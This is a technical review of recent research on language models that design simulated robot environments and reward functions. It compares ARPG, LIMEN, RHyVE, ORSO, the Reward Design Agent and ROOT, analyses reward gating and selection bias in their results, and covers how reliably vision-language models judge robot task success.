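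Repeating the corrections would help only up to a point. In the paper's mathematical model, each round fixes a fraction α of the faults and introduces faults into a fraction β of the sound parts, so the faulty share eventually settles at

β / (α + β)

The paper uses β for the damage a correction does to other files, but the same arithmetic works for checklist items. With the audit's rates, the share of faulty items falls from 49% to 25% after one round and 19% after two, and it never drops below about 18%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the faults that survive the first round are likely to be harder to fix.

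The bigger weakness is that the other 290 files never went through a checklist, because the agents that wrote them were confident. Nobody inspected those files for faults in the audit, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Other evidence suggests that agents' confidence is a poor guide. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted a 77% success rate. Agents may be better or worse at judging MDP files, but if they are equally overconfident, they would seldom trigger a check. ARPG could run the checklist on every file, or at least on a random sample of those the agents were confident about. It could also tell agents to look for bugs when they rate their confidence, which produced the best-calibrated estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

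### Three scores for the same attempt

Je-Gal and colleagues gave every attempt three separate scores:

- **Formulation:** whether the MDP makes sense for the task. One researcher, who did not know which system had written it, marked it against a detailed list of criteria. An attempt also passed automatically if its policy succeeded.
- **Running code:** whether the environment ran in the simulator without errors.
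- **Policy:** whether the trained policy succeeded in at least 16 of 20 test episodes.

People wrote the success test for the humanoid. An episode succeeds if the robot stays up for all 16 seconds and averages at least 0.5 metres per second. After the first second, the robot must also stay nearly upright and face roughly forward.

The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), making a four-legged robot walk (Ant), making a humanoid walk, moving an arm's gripper to a target (Reach) and lifting an object (Lift). ARPG used GPT-5.2 throughout. The baselines were GPT-5.2 given up to five rounds of error messages, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.2, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each cell below shows passes out of ten attempts for formulation, running code and policy, in that order.

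| Task | ARPG | GPT-5.2 with error messages | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Ant | 10, 9, 9 | 2, 3, 1 | 4, 8, 4 | 0, 9, 0 |
| Humanoid | 9, 7, 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 5, 1 | 0, 9, 0 |
| Reach | 9, 9, 9 | 0, 6, 0 | 4, 3, 2 | 5, 10, 3 |
| Lift | 10, 9, 4 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3 also tried to write everything in one pass, but in 50 attempts each, neither produced an environment that ran.

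Claude Code's environments ran in 47 of 50 attempts and ARPG's in 44, but Claude Code's produced a successful policy only 13 times, compared with 36 for ARPG's. Part of that difference may come from the language model, so Codex, which used the same model as ARPG, is a better comparison. On the four harder tasks, Codex produced a successful policy in seven of 40 attempts and ARPG in 26, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The results for single tasks are less certain, and the difference on the humanoid, four successes against one, could easily be chance.

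The formulation score is the least reliable of the three. One person assigned it, and under the criteria for both walking tasks, a reward fails if forward progress is "only indirectly gated", for example because the code multiplies it by a posture score. One of the researchers' theories is that such gating keeps policies from learning, so low formulation scores are not independent evidence for that theory.

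Codex's score also depended heavily on how the researchers described the task. With a shorter description of the humanoid task, its formulation score rose from one in ten to seven in ten, close to the eight in ten that ARPG reached with the older GPT-5.0. Codex may have struggled more with the long description than with designing an MDP. The paper gives no policy results for the short description, so it doesn't show whether the better formulations led to better walking.

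ARPG's environments also run more often than they produce successful policies. On Lift, all ten of its MDPs passed the formulation test and nine environments ran, but only four policies succeeded. Je-Gal and colleagues say that such failures often come from badly balanced reward weights or mixed-up coordinate systems. ARPG's implementation agents correct errors in the code, but the paper describes no step in which an agent rewrites the reward after seeing a trained policy fail, as GPT-4 does in Eureka. Adding that step might help both ARPG and the baselines.

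Other systems that generate robot tasks show the same gap. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li et al.) cites figures from GenSim2, whose simpler tasks ran without errors 94% of the time, but the robot solved only 78% of them. For RoboGen, the figures were 94% and 58%.

### What the fixed order adds

To test the effect of the fixed order, the researchers had ARPG's agents write their files in parallel, with error correction kept on. The environments ran at least as often as before, but on the four harder tasks only two of 40 attempts produced a successful policy, down from 26. Successes fell less overall when the researchers kept the order and removed error correction, but on Reach they fell from nine to one. They fell from nine to six on Ant and from four to three on the humanoid.

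So if several agents share the work of writing an MDP, they need to see each other's files. But the experiment doesn't show that the work needs several agents. One useful comparison missing from the paper is a single Codex session instructed to write the same seven files in the same order.

ARPG set up the humanoid task in 4.5 minutes, compared with 12 for Codex and 24 for Claude Code, even though it uses several agents. It also used about 0.25 million tokens, while Claude Code used 7.9 million. Nearly all of Claude Code's tokens were cached text that it had already processed, which usually costs much less, so the two differ less in price than in tokens.

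### A reward that favours standing still

One of Claude Code's failed humanoid rewards has this form, leaving out the penalties for hopping, crouching, vertical movement and falling:

3.5 · tanh(v) · u · h + 1.0u + 0.8h + 0.5z

The function tanh turns the forward speed v into a number between 0 and 1. The other three variables score how upright the robot is (u), how well it faces forward (h) and whether its height is normal (z). Only the first term rewards walking, and the code multiplies it by both u and h. These multipliers are gates in a different sense from HARBOR's, because they reduce the walking reward when the robot's posture is poor.

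The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements from the paper. We assume that the three scores run from 0 to 1, the robot is always at its normal height and no penalties apply. In the stumble, v is 0.3 metres per second, u is 0.5 and h is 0.6, so tanh(v) is about 0.29.

| Behaviour | Walking term | Posture terms | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand perfectly still | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
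| Stumble forward | 0.31 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| Stumble forward, without the gates | 1.02 | 1.48 | 2.50 |
| Walk upright at 0.5 m/s | 1.62 | 2.30 | 3.92 |

Walking well earns more than standing still, so the reward ranks the finished behaviours correctly in this comparison. But with the gates, a robot that stumbles forward earns less than one that stands still, so training may push it back towards standing. Removing the gates makes stumbling earn slightly more than standing, which encourages further attempts to walk.

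Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that the gates weaken the signal a robot needs to discover walking. This is plausible, but they inferred it from reading the failed rewards and did not remove the gates and train again. There is also reason to doubt it. Once a robot has learned to stand, u and h are close to 1, so the gates barely reduce its reward for a slow, careful step. Moving at 0.3 metres per second while fully upright earns 3.32, compared with 2.30 for standing still. The failure could instead come from the large penalties or from something outside the reward.

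ARPG's reward does not rule out the same trap, even though it adds the terms instead of multiplying them. Standing still earns 0. If h is the cosine of the heading error, the stumbling robot is facing about 0.93 radians (53 degrees) off course. Ignoring sideways drift, it earns

0.3 − 0.93λ₁ − 0.5λ₂

With equal weights, this is above zero only if the weights are below about 0.21. The paper's example doesn't give their values. One advantage of adding the terms is that a small increase in speed earns the same extra reward in any posture. Under Claude Code's reward, the stumbling robot gets only 30% of the extra reward an upright robot would get for the same increase.

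### Other ways for the parts to conflict

Claude Code's failed rewards for Ant also multiply forward speed by uprightness and heading. In one, the robot can earn up to 1.7 per step from posture alone while standing still. Je-Gal and colleagues also found failures that come from different mismatches.

One of Codex's designs for Ant gives the robot its velocity relative to its own body as an observation, but rewards velocity along the simulator's +X axis. The two are equal only while the robot faces +X. If the reward also used body-relative velocity, a robot walking in circles would get the full reward for forward speed, much like the bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998.

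Codex's failed humanoid design ends the episode if any part of the robot other than its feet presses on something with more than 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram object. Putting a hand on the ground to break a fall could therefore end the episode, which gives the robot little chance to learn to recover. The design also ends the episode if the robot's base drops below 0.85 metres, while ARPG's limit is 0.6 metres.

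In Lift, some of Claude Code's reward functions give no credit for raising the object until a yes-or-no test detects that the gripper is holding it. The robot still gets some reward for approaching the object and for setting its fingers the right distance apart. But if the grasp test is too strict, the robot can start to lift the object and get no credit for lifting it.

These examples show how a task can go wrong, but not how often each fault occurs or whether fixing it would be enough. The researchers chose them as representative cases and did not count faults across all the failures.

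### Designing observations and rewards together

A good reward doesn't help much if the policy can't observe what it needs to earn it. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* with LIMEN, a system that searches for observations and rewards together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes two functions, one that selects and processes what the policy observes and one that computes the reward. LIMEN trains three policies on each pair of functions, measures their success rate with a test that people supplied, and asks Claude for a revision. It groups the pairs by the number of observations and the length of the reward code, and keeps the best in each group so that the search doesn't commit to one design too early. Each search tries 30 pairs.

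The researchers compared this joint search with searches that changed only the observations or only the reward, and trained ten new policies on the best result of each. In one grid-world task, where the agent has to put one object next to another, the joint search and the observation search both reached 99%, while the reward search reached 19%. The standard observation is a 7×7 patch of squares around the agent. A reward function can reward the agent for moving closer to an object, but the agent can't easily learn which way to go if the object is outside that patch. LIMEN's observation adds the distances between the objects and the nearest free square for putting one down.

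A robot arm following a moving target had the opposite problem. The observation search kept a reward function that gave reward only for complete success, and its policies never succeeded, probably because the untrained arm almost never earned any reward. The reward search reached 70%. So improving only the observations or only the reward can fail completely, depending on which one is limiting the robot.

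The joint search was the only one that avoided such a collapse on all five tasks, but on the arm task it reached only 45%, well below the reward search. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that its 94 observations made learning harder, though they did not test this. Some of those observations give the target's future positions, calculated from a formula for its path that a real robot would rarely know.

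The searches were also less reliable than they appear in the main results, which come from one search per task. When the researchers ran five searches on the hardest grid-world task, three never got above 10%. The winning design for the arm scored 67% during the search but 45% when the researchers retrained it for the same length of time, so selection had probably inflated its score, as it can in Eureka.

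LIMEN also provides some evidence about multiplying rewards by posture. In another task, a Unitree Go1 has to stay near its starting point while the simulator pushes it. An early reward function multiplied the position term by uprightness, and a later one did not. The success rate rose from 32% to 55%, as the theory about the humanoid predicts. But the later version also gave the policy new observations, including its position at several scales, and these may account for some or all of the improvement. A proper test would change only the multiplication and train both versions with several random seeds.

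## Diagnostics and RHyVE: testing reward code before it is trusted

Reading a reward function rarely shows whether a robot will learn from it. Training a policy on it is a more direct test, but it is slow, and a short training run can make a good reward look bad. Two 2026 studies treat a generated reward as a guess to be tested. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues run a brief training session and look for known kinds of failure. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues examine when in training a comparison between rewards can be trusted.

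### Three ways a generated reward fails

The first study covers nine grid worlds, including the key-and-door task DoorKey-8×8, and four simulated robots: two arms that reach for a target, a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues sorted the faults they found into three classes:

- **Reward flooding.** Small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing, as with the arm that hovers beside the cube. One function for DoorKey paid 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
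- **Misunderstanding the interface.** The code misuses the environment's actions or variables. In these grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some rewards got the numbers wrong.
- **Weak shaping.** The intermediate rewards are too small to guide the agent. The prompt for revisions warns that a bonus of 0.1 may be too little. This fault was rare, and it is hard to tell apart from a learning algorithm that simply failed.

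Better documentation seems to prevent most interface errors. When the prompt listed every action and variable, all accepted reward functions passed an automatic check for undocumented variables and invalid action numbers.

### Diagnosis from a short training run

The method tests and revises a reward as follows:

1. The language model writes a reward function, and software runs it on dummy inputs to catch crashes.
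2. PPO trains an agent on the reward for 500 episodes. This short run is called a probe.
3. The software records the success rate and the average reward per episode. If the success rate is at least 95%, revision stops.
4. Otherwise, the software compares the two numbers with fixed thresholds and writes any warnings that apply.
5. The model receives its old code, the numbers, the warnings and a standing list of common faults, and writes a new version.

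After at most three revisions, a new agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that shaping may be too weak. A third rule checks for stalled learning but needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applies to a 500-episode probe. None of the rules checks for a misread interface.

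In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave the same reward as opening the door. The success rate in the probe was 29%. Haiku removed the holding bonus and added rewards for exploring, and the next two probes reached 67% and 78%. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

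The published thresholds would not have triggered a warning in any of these rounds, since the success rate was always above 20%. Haiku apparently found the fault using only its code, the numbers and the standing list.

### How much revision helped

The table shows average success rates over ten seeds for four of the grid worlds.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Human-written |
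|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Revision helped a lot on the first two tasks. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, revision undid only part of the harm caused by the first draft, and the agent did better without any shaping.

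Some of these gains come from the standing list of faults rather than from diagnosis. When Haiku received only the numbers from the probe, its revised rewards reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The automatic warnings account for the remaining gain, which is small enough to be chance.

Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter test in which the models got the same full instructions for the first draft and the revision. They tried Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. None of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain from revision after correction for multiple tests. The largest gain was for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, which rose from 84.2% to 99.9%; four seeds improved and six tied.

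Writing three rewards and keeping the one with the best probe result also worked well, scoring 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. The evidence supports trying out a reward and telling the model what commonly goes wrong, but it doesn't yet show that automatic diagnosis adds much.

### How close the tasks are to robot tasks

Like cube stacking, the grid worlds require the agent to complete steps in order, with no reward from the task itself until the end. But they have only seven possible actions and no physics, and the reward function can read what the agent is carrying directly from the software. On a real robot, someone has to work out from sensors whether the gripper is holding the cube.

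The gains were much smaller on the simulated arms. On the harder reaching task, the success rate was 6.5% without shaping and 12.8% with the revised reward. On the easier one, the revised reward reached 73.7%, slightly below the first draft's 77.0%.

The diagnosis was harmful on the runner and the hopper. These tasks have no success test, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even when the average reward was as high as about 2,000. This mismatch triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and Haiku kept removing useful reward terms. The hopper ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 when it trained on its standard reward for the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or flat. The new rule stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results.

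False alarms can also occur in tasks that do have a success test. The average on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% with the reward-hacking rule switched off, though each figure comes from only three runs. One likely reason is that an agent learning from a good reward may collect the bonuses for the key and the door well before it first reaches the goal. At that stage, its numbers look the same as those of reward flooding.

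### Why the best reward can change during training

Wu and colleagues study this dependence on timing. Their main task is opening a cabinet drawer with a simulated Franka arm, which Ma and colleagues also used to test Eureka. A reward for opening the drawer gives no useful signal to a policy that cannot yet find the handle. A reward for approaching the handle helps that policy, but a more skilled one may collect it without pulling the drawer open. Which reward is better therefore depends on how capable the current policy is.

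Training each reward from scratch mixes this effect with luck, since one policy may happen to touch the handle early. RHyVE instead starts every comparison from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, the network that estimates future reward, and the state of the learning algorithm. It makes one copy for each reward, trains each copy briefly, and scores them all with the same task metric. For reward k at checkpoint t, the score is

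J(t, k) = Eval(Train(checkpoint t, reward k, L updates))

The software repeats the comparison and counts it as informative if at least 75% of the repeats have the same winner and the lower 95% confidence bound on the winner's lead is above 0.01.

The table shows which of three hand-designed rewards, here called A, B and C, won most often, and the share of repeats it won. Bold marks the informative comparisons.

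| Checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | **C, 100%** | **C, 100%** |
| 1,500 | **B, 75%** | **B, 100%** | C, 50% | **C, 100%** |
| 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

No comparison at the first checkpoint was informative, which fits the idea that you cannot tell which reward is better by testing with a weak policy. But none was informative at the last checkpoint either, so the ranking did not become steadily clearer as the policy improved. At checkpoint 1,500, reward B won every repeat after 100 updates and reward C won every repeat after 400, and both results passed the test, so the length of the trial can matter as much as the policy's skill.

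### When RHyVE switches rewards

If one reward wins consistently from the first informative checkpoint onwards, RHyVE uses it throughout. If an early winner later loses to a different stable winner, RHyVE trains on the first reward and then switches to the second. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch.

On the drawer task, the successful schedule began with a reward that gives frequent feedback, then switched to one that closely follows the task. The table shows the average success score over eight seeds, at its peak and at the end of training.

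| Schedule | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training to match the cost of testing | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Switch to task reward at epoch 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Switch to task reward at epoch 100 | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Switching at epoch 50 gave the best result, but the evidence is weak. Its peak was higher than that of the task reward alone on only five of the eight seeds, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Extra training closes most of the gap in peak score but not the gap in final score. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues report a peak of only 0.185 for what appears to be the same switch.

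It is also unclear how much the checkpoint comparisons contributed. The best schedule switched at 50, while the first informative checkpoint was 1,000. If both numbers count the same units, the comparisons did not identify the switch point. Wu and colleagues also chose between schedules using three development seeds and tested the choice on five held-out seeds, where switching at 50 reached a peak of 0.394.

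For rewards written by a language model, the results depended on the set of candidates. In one set, switching at 50 raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639. In another, it raised the peak only from 0.145 to 0.207, and not switching did better on the development seeds.

Other results were negative:

- On a ball-balancing task, every schedule reached the maximum score, so switching could not help.
- On a cube-stacking task, every schedule failed almost completely. Choosing between rewards is no use if the robot learns from none of them.
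- Three automatic selectors that could change the reward during training reached peaks of 0.051 to 0.113 on the drawer task. They did worse than using the task reward throughout.

### Spreading a limited budget with ORSO

Li and colleagues note in their survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* that tests for ordinary software usually come with the code and take little compute to rerun. Testing a reward, however, requires training a policy. In RHyVE, the number of training updates is the number of checkpoints times the number of rewards times the length of each trial. Four checkpoints, three rewards and 400 updates per trial require 4,800 updates without repeats, and 16 rewards would require 25,600. On the drawer task, testing took 29 minutes for three rewards and 98 minutes for ten. With ten rewards, the test identified the best one only half the time.

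*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a policy to the end for every candidate reward. It treats the choice of reward as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep playing. Each reward has its own policy. ORSO picks a reward, trains its policy for about a hundredth of a normal run, scores the policy on the task metric, and uses the score to choose which policy to train next.

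Suppose there are 16 candidate rewards but only enough computing time for five full training runs, which would leave 11 rewards untested. If the same time is divided into 500 short slices, each reward can have ten, leaving 340 for the promising ones. The equal start is only an illustration, because ORSO adapts its choice of reward from one slice to the next.

D³RB, the best selection rule tested, estimates how far each reward's policy has fallen short during training and allocates further training to keep the total shortfalls balanced. A poor reward quickly builds up a large shortfall, so it gets few further slices of training. A greedier rule may commit to a reward that produces fast progress on the first steps but never leads to completion of the full task.

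The tests of ORSO used six simulated tasks, reward functions written by GPT-4, and budgets of five, ten or 15 full training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's policies scored 56% higher on average than policies produced by training with every candidate reward function to the end. ORSO on one GPU was about as fast as this simpler method on up to eight GPUs.

ORSO's mathematical guarantee assumes that one reward has the highest cumulative score at every stage. The drawer results suggest that this assumption can fail, because reward A led at the first checkpoint and reward C at later ones. ORSO may still work in such cases, but the proof would not cover them. Wu and colleagues' automatic selectors are simpler than ORSO, so their failure does not show whether ORSO would work.

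### Why the best-looking reward looks too good

A simple case shows how much picking the best of many noisy scores, as Eureka does, can inflate the winner's score. Suppose 16 rewards all produce policies with a true success rate of 60%, and each measured rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average maximum of 16 standard normal draws as about 1.77. The best measured rate will therefore be about

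60 + 1.77 × 5 = 68.9%

on average. The winner looks nearly 9 points better than it is, even though there was nothing to choose between the rewards.

If the rewards really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When their true success rates are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, and the measurement error has standard deviation e, the average overstatement is

1.77 × e² / √(s² + e²)

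With both at 5 points, the winner appears 12.5 points above the average candidate, and about half of that lead is luck.

Testing a policy with a true success rate of 60% on 100 rollouts gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. More rollouts would give a more precise measurement of only that policy, and training again on the same reward with another seed can produce a very different one. On the drawer task, the peak score for the task reward had a standard deviation of 0.28 between seeds. Reducing the standard error of its average to 0.05 would take about 32 training runs. Doing the same for 16 equally variable rewards would take more than 500.

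### What fresh seeds can correct

The remedy is to choose a reward using one set of seeds, retrain with new ones, and report only the second result. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how large the correction can be, though for rewards that no language model wrote. Two search methods each tried 120 settings of a fixed reward formula on DoorKey-8×8 and UnlockPickup, using three seeds per task. With ten new seeds per task, the three best rewards from the more sophisticated method lost between 0.10 and 0.18 on a learning score that runs from 0 to 1.

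The three best rewards from random search scored between 0.02 and 0.11 higher when retested with fresh seeds, so retesting does not always lower scores. The more sophisticated method had led random search by 0.707 to 0.610 before the retest, but afterwards its best score was 0.596, against 0.632 for random search.

Using more seeds during selection also helps. According to *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tuning settings with ten or fewer seeds often makes results look too good, and this bias approaches zero as the number of seeds grows. Hu and Tang found a similar pattern when language models repeatedly revised their own instructions. Final scores on the examples used for selection were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 examples and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

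But fresh seeds repeat the same test in the same environment, so they cannot reveal a weakness that the environment never exposes. Metoyer later added an action, absent from the search, that let the agent collect reward by resetting part of the reward's internal state. With this action available, the selected reward's learning score on DoorKey fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

A wrong success criterion causes the same problem. If the test counts a batted cube as lifted, a policy that lifts the cube properly in 20% of attempts and bats it in another 70% scores 90%. Running more seeds will only make that figure more precise. Checking whether the gripper still holds the cube two seconds later would expose the mistake.

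## Reward Design Agent: judging the robot's behaviour from video

Adding one condition to the success test would catch a robot that bats the cube instead of lifting it, but other requirements are harder to write as code. For example, someone might ask a humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a goal. If the success test checks only where the package ends up, a robot that throws it there will pass.

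In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they ran Eureka on the task. The resulting policy succeeded in 95% of episodes, but it kicked or threw the package. Eureka's text feedback lists training statistics, which can be much the same whether the robot throws the package or pushes it. The Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to watch the robot and describe what it did wrong.

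### From a video to a new reward

People supply the instruction and the simulated environment, including its success test. GPT-5 then does all the writing and watching:

1. It splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one.
2. It writes four reward functions for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks.
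3. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward, and software records three rollouts per policy.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from each rollout, together with the reward code and the value of each reward term over time. It gives every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
5. The software averages these scores and keeps the reward with the highest average.
6. GPT-5 summarises the recurring failures, rewords a subtask if necessary, and revises the winning reward.

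A search lasts five rounds. The biggest change from Eureka is in step 5, which chooses a reward using a video judge's assessment instead of the task metric.

In one round of the package task, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the subtask about hand placement a score of 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both palms. It then multiplied the rewards for moving the box by the score of the worse-placed hand. Over the whole search, the policy's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the policy was already delivering the package every time while the rating was still low.

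Multiplying rewards like this could stop an untrained robot from learning to push at all. Je-Gal and colleagues suspected a similar problem with Claude Code's humanoid rewards. The risk is smaller here because RDA can start each round from the best policy so far, which already reaches the box.

The same example shows a weakness in step 4. GPT-5 cited a reward term called hand contact as evidence that the hands were barely touching the box, because its value never came near 1. Despite its name, the term in the revised code measures how close the hands are to a single point at the centre of the box's rear face. A hand at distance d metres scores e^(−5d), multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 behind the box. Two palms flat on the box, each 20 cm from the centre, would score only about 0.36. The revision marks no change to this part, so the earlier version probably worked the same way. A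 low value may therefore be weak evidence that the hands were barely touching the box.

### What RDA improved

The tests covered 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. The baselines were Eureka with the same model and computing budget, the benchmarks' hand-written rewards, and a reward given only for success. Lee and colleagues measured alignment, meaning how well the behaviour matched the instruction, by having GPT-4.1 rate videos of the final policies from 1 to 5. For each policy, they averaged four ratings of each of five videos and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. They report no human ratings.

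| Method | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Reward for success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

RDA's advantage on the tabletop tasks comes almost entirely from two of them, standing a peg upright and plugging in a charger. Eureka scored better on both measures at inserting a peg. The hand-written humanoid rewards were at a disadvantage on alignment because HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves.

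The humanoid results raise doubts about the alignment measure. On a basketball task, RDA's policies received a perfect alignment score of 1.00 but never made a basket. Lee and colleagues explain that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it, so the success test does not seem to be at fault. GPT-4.1 seems to have given full marks to a robot that did only the first half of the task. Without basketball, RDA's lead over Eureka on humanoid alignment shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

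The charger task has a similar problem. It requires the plug to be within 5 mm of its final position, and a gap of a few millimetres is easy to miss in a video. RDA's policies met this requirement 67% of the time, yet their alignment score was also 1.00.

RDA's ablation on the package and charger tasks suggests that video analysis helps most. Eureka's alignment score averaged 0.31 on these two tasks. Starting each round from the previous best policy raised the average to 0.35, adding video analysis raised it to 0.82, and splitting the task into subtasks raised it to 0.84. Adding subtasks also raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.00, but this gain is uncertain because the full system averaged 0.83 on the same tasks in the main results.

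Using one candidate reward per round instead of eight also lowered alignment to 0.46 and success to 0.20. Using eight requires a lot of compute on the humanoid tasks, where a complete search takes 240 to 360 GPU-hours.

The package video is good evidence that RDA can fix a behaviour problem that success rates don't show. The size of the average improvement is less certain, because one OpenAI model chose the rewards and another graded the results, and both may have missed the same problems.

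### ROOT: searching for a gait that someone describes

How a robot moves matters even more when the request is for a particular style of movement. In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), agents search for rewards that make legged robots move as a user describes. A robot can walk forward at the right speed without trotting, where diagonally opposite legs move together, or pacing, where the two legs on the same side move together.

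ROOT keeps every experiment, including the failures, in a tree. Each entry holds the reward, the trained policy, the planned change, the measurements, a description of the video and a short lesson. RF-Agent also keeps a tree but uses a formula to pick which reward to revise next, whereas ROOT's agents discuss the choice. A proposer suggests which earlier reward to revise and how, a critic looks for flaws and overlooked experiments, and a strategist turns the discussion into one plan. Another agent writes the reward, and a policy trains on it from scratch. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then describes the robot's behaviour from videos filmed at several angles. The proposer is instructed to trust the measurements over the video description if they conflict.

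The user only writes the description. Nobody corrects the robot during the search, and people otherwise take part only as raters afterwards. But for the trot and pace, the researchers wrote ROOT's prompt to require certain reward terms, including one for the timing of foot contacts, which comes close to defining the gait.

The tests covered seven tasks with four simulated robots. For example, a Unitree Go2 had to trot, pace and canter, and a four-legged "ant" had to crawl sideways like a crab. Three vision-language models, all different from the one used during the search, rated posture and leg coordination from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, and the best baseline, Language to Rewards, averaged 3.56.

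For the trot and pace, Sadikoglu and colleagues also calculated an accuracy from the simulator's state by multiplying scores for staying upright, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating foot contacts and moving smoothly. The table includes LAPP, a method that learns its reward from a language model's preferences between rollouts.

| Method | Trot rating | Trot accuracy | Pace rating | Pace accuracy |
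|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 4.50 | 78.4% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 4.56 | 74.9% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 4.39 | 13.7% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% | 4.17 | 7.5% |

The judges could barely tell ROOT's trot from one that scored below 10% on accuracy. They may still have read the legs correctly, because accuracy is a product of several factors and one low factor pulls down the whole score. For example, a robot that trots on the spot would score badly on speed even if it coordinated its legs well. But a user who asked for a robot that trots forward would not want that, so the judges' rating alone is a poor guide to whether the request was met.

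Human raters compared videos of ROOT and the baselines on three behaviours without knowing which was which. They preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the comparisons that were not ties, which ranges from practically an even split to a modest advantage. Raters favoured ROOT on both ant tasks even though other methods had higher foot-contact accuracy, so the measurements do not capture everything people look for.

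On the three ablation tasks, removing the record of past experiments cut the average rating from 3.98 to 2.80 and accuracy from 51% to 11%. Removing video feedback as well cut them to 1.84 and 2%. The researchers did not remove video alone, so its value to the full system is unknown. The error margins come from repeated tests of one selected policy, so they don't include variation between searches, and another search might find a better or worse reward.

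The trot transferred to a real Go2 without further training. In seven or eight trials per controller, its stepping rhythm was more regular than with Unitree's own controller, but Unitree's kept the diagonal legs more closely in sync.

### How often video judges are wrong

Both systems depend on a model's ability to see what happened. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test of this ability. It tests whether 13 models can tell if each of 2,197 attempts at handling objects succeeded. The attempts come from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, which makes them harder to spot than staged ones.

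They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a judge recognises and the share of failures it recognises. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77. Gemma 4 31B, one of the three judges on ROOT's panel, came second at 0.75. Five models built specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

Judges do well when an object visibly moves to the right or wrong place, and badly when success depends on physical contact, such as whether a peg is fully inserted. Gemini 3 Flash scored from 0.60 on the hardest sources to 0.90 on the easiest, and no model passed 0.60 on the assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success. Longer reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than correct ones.

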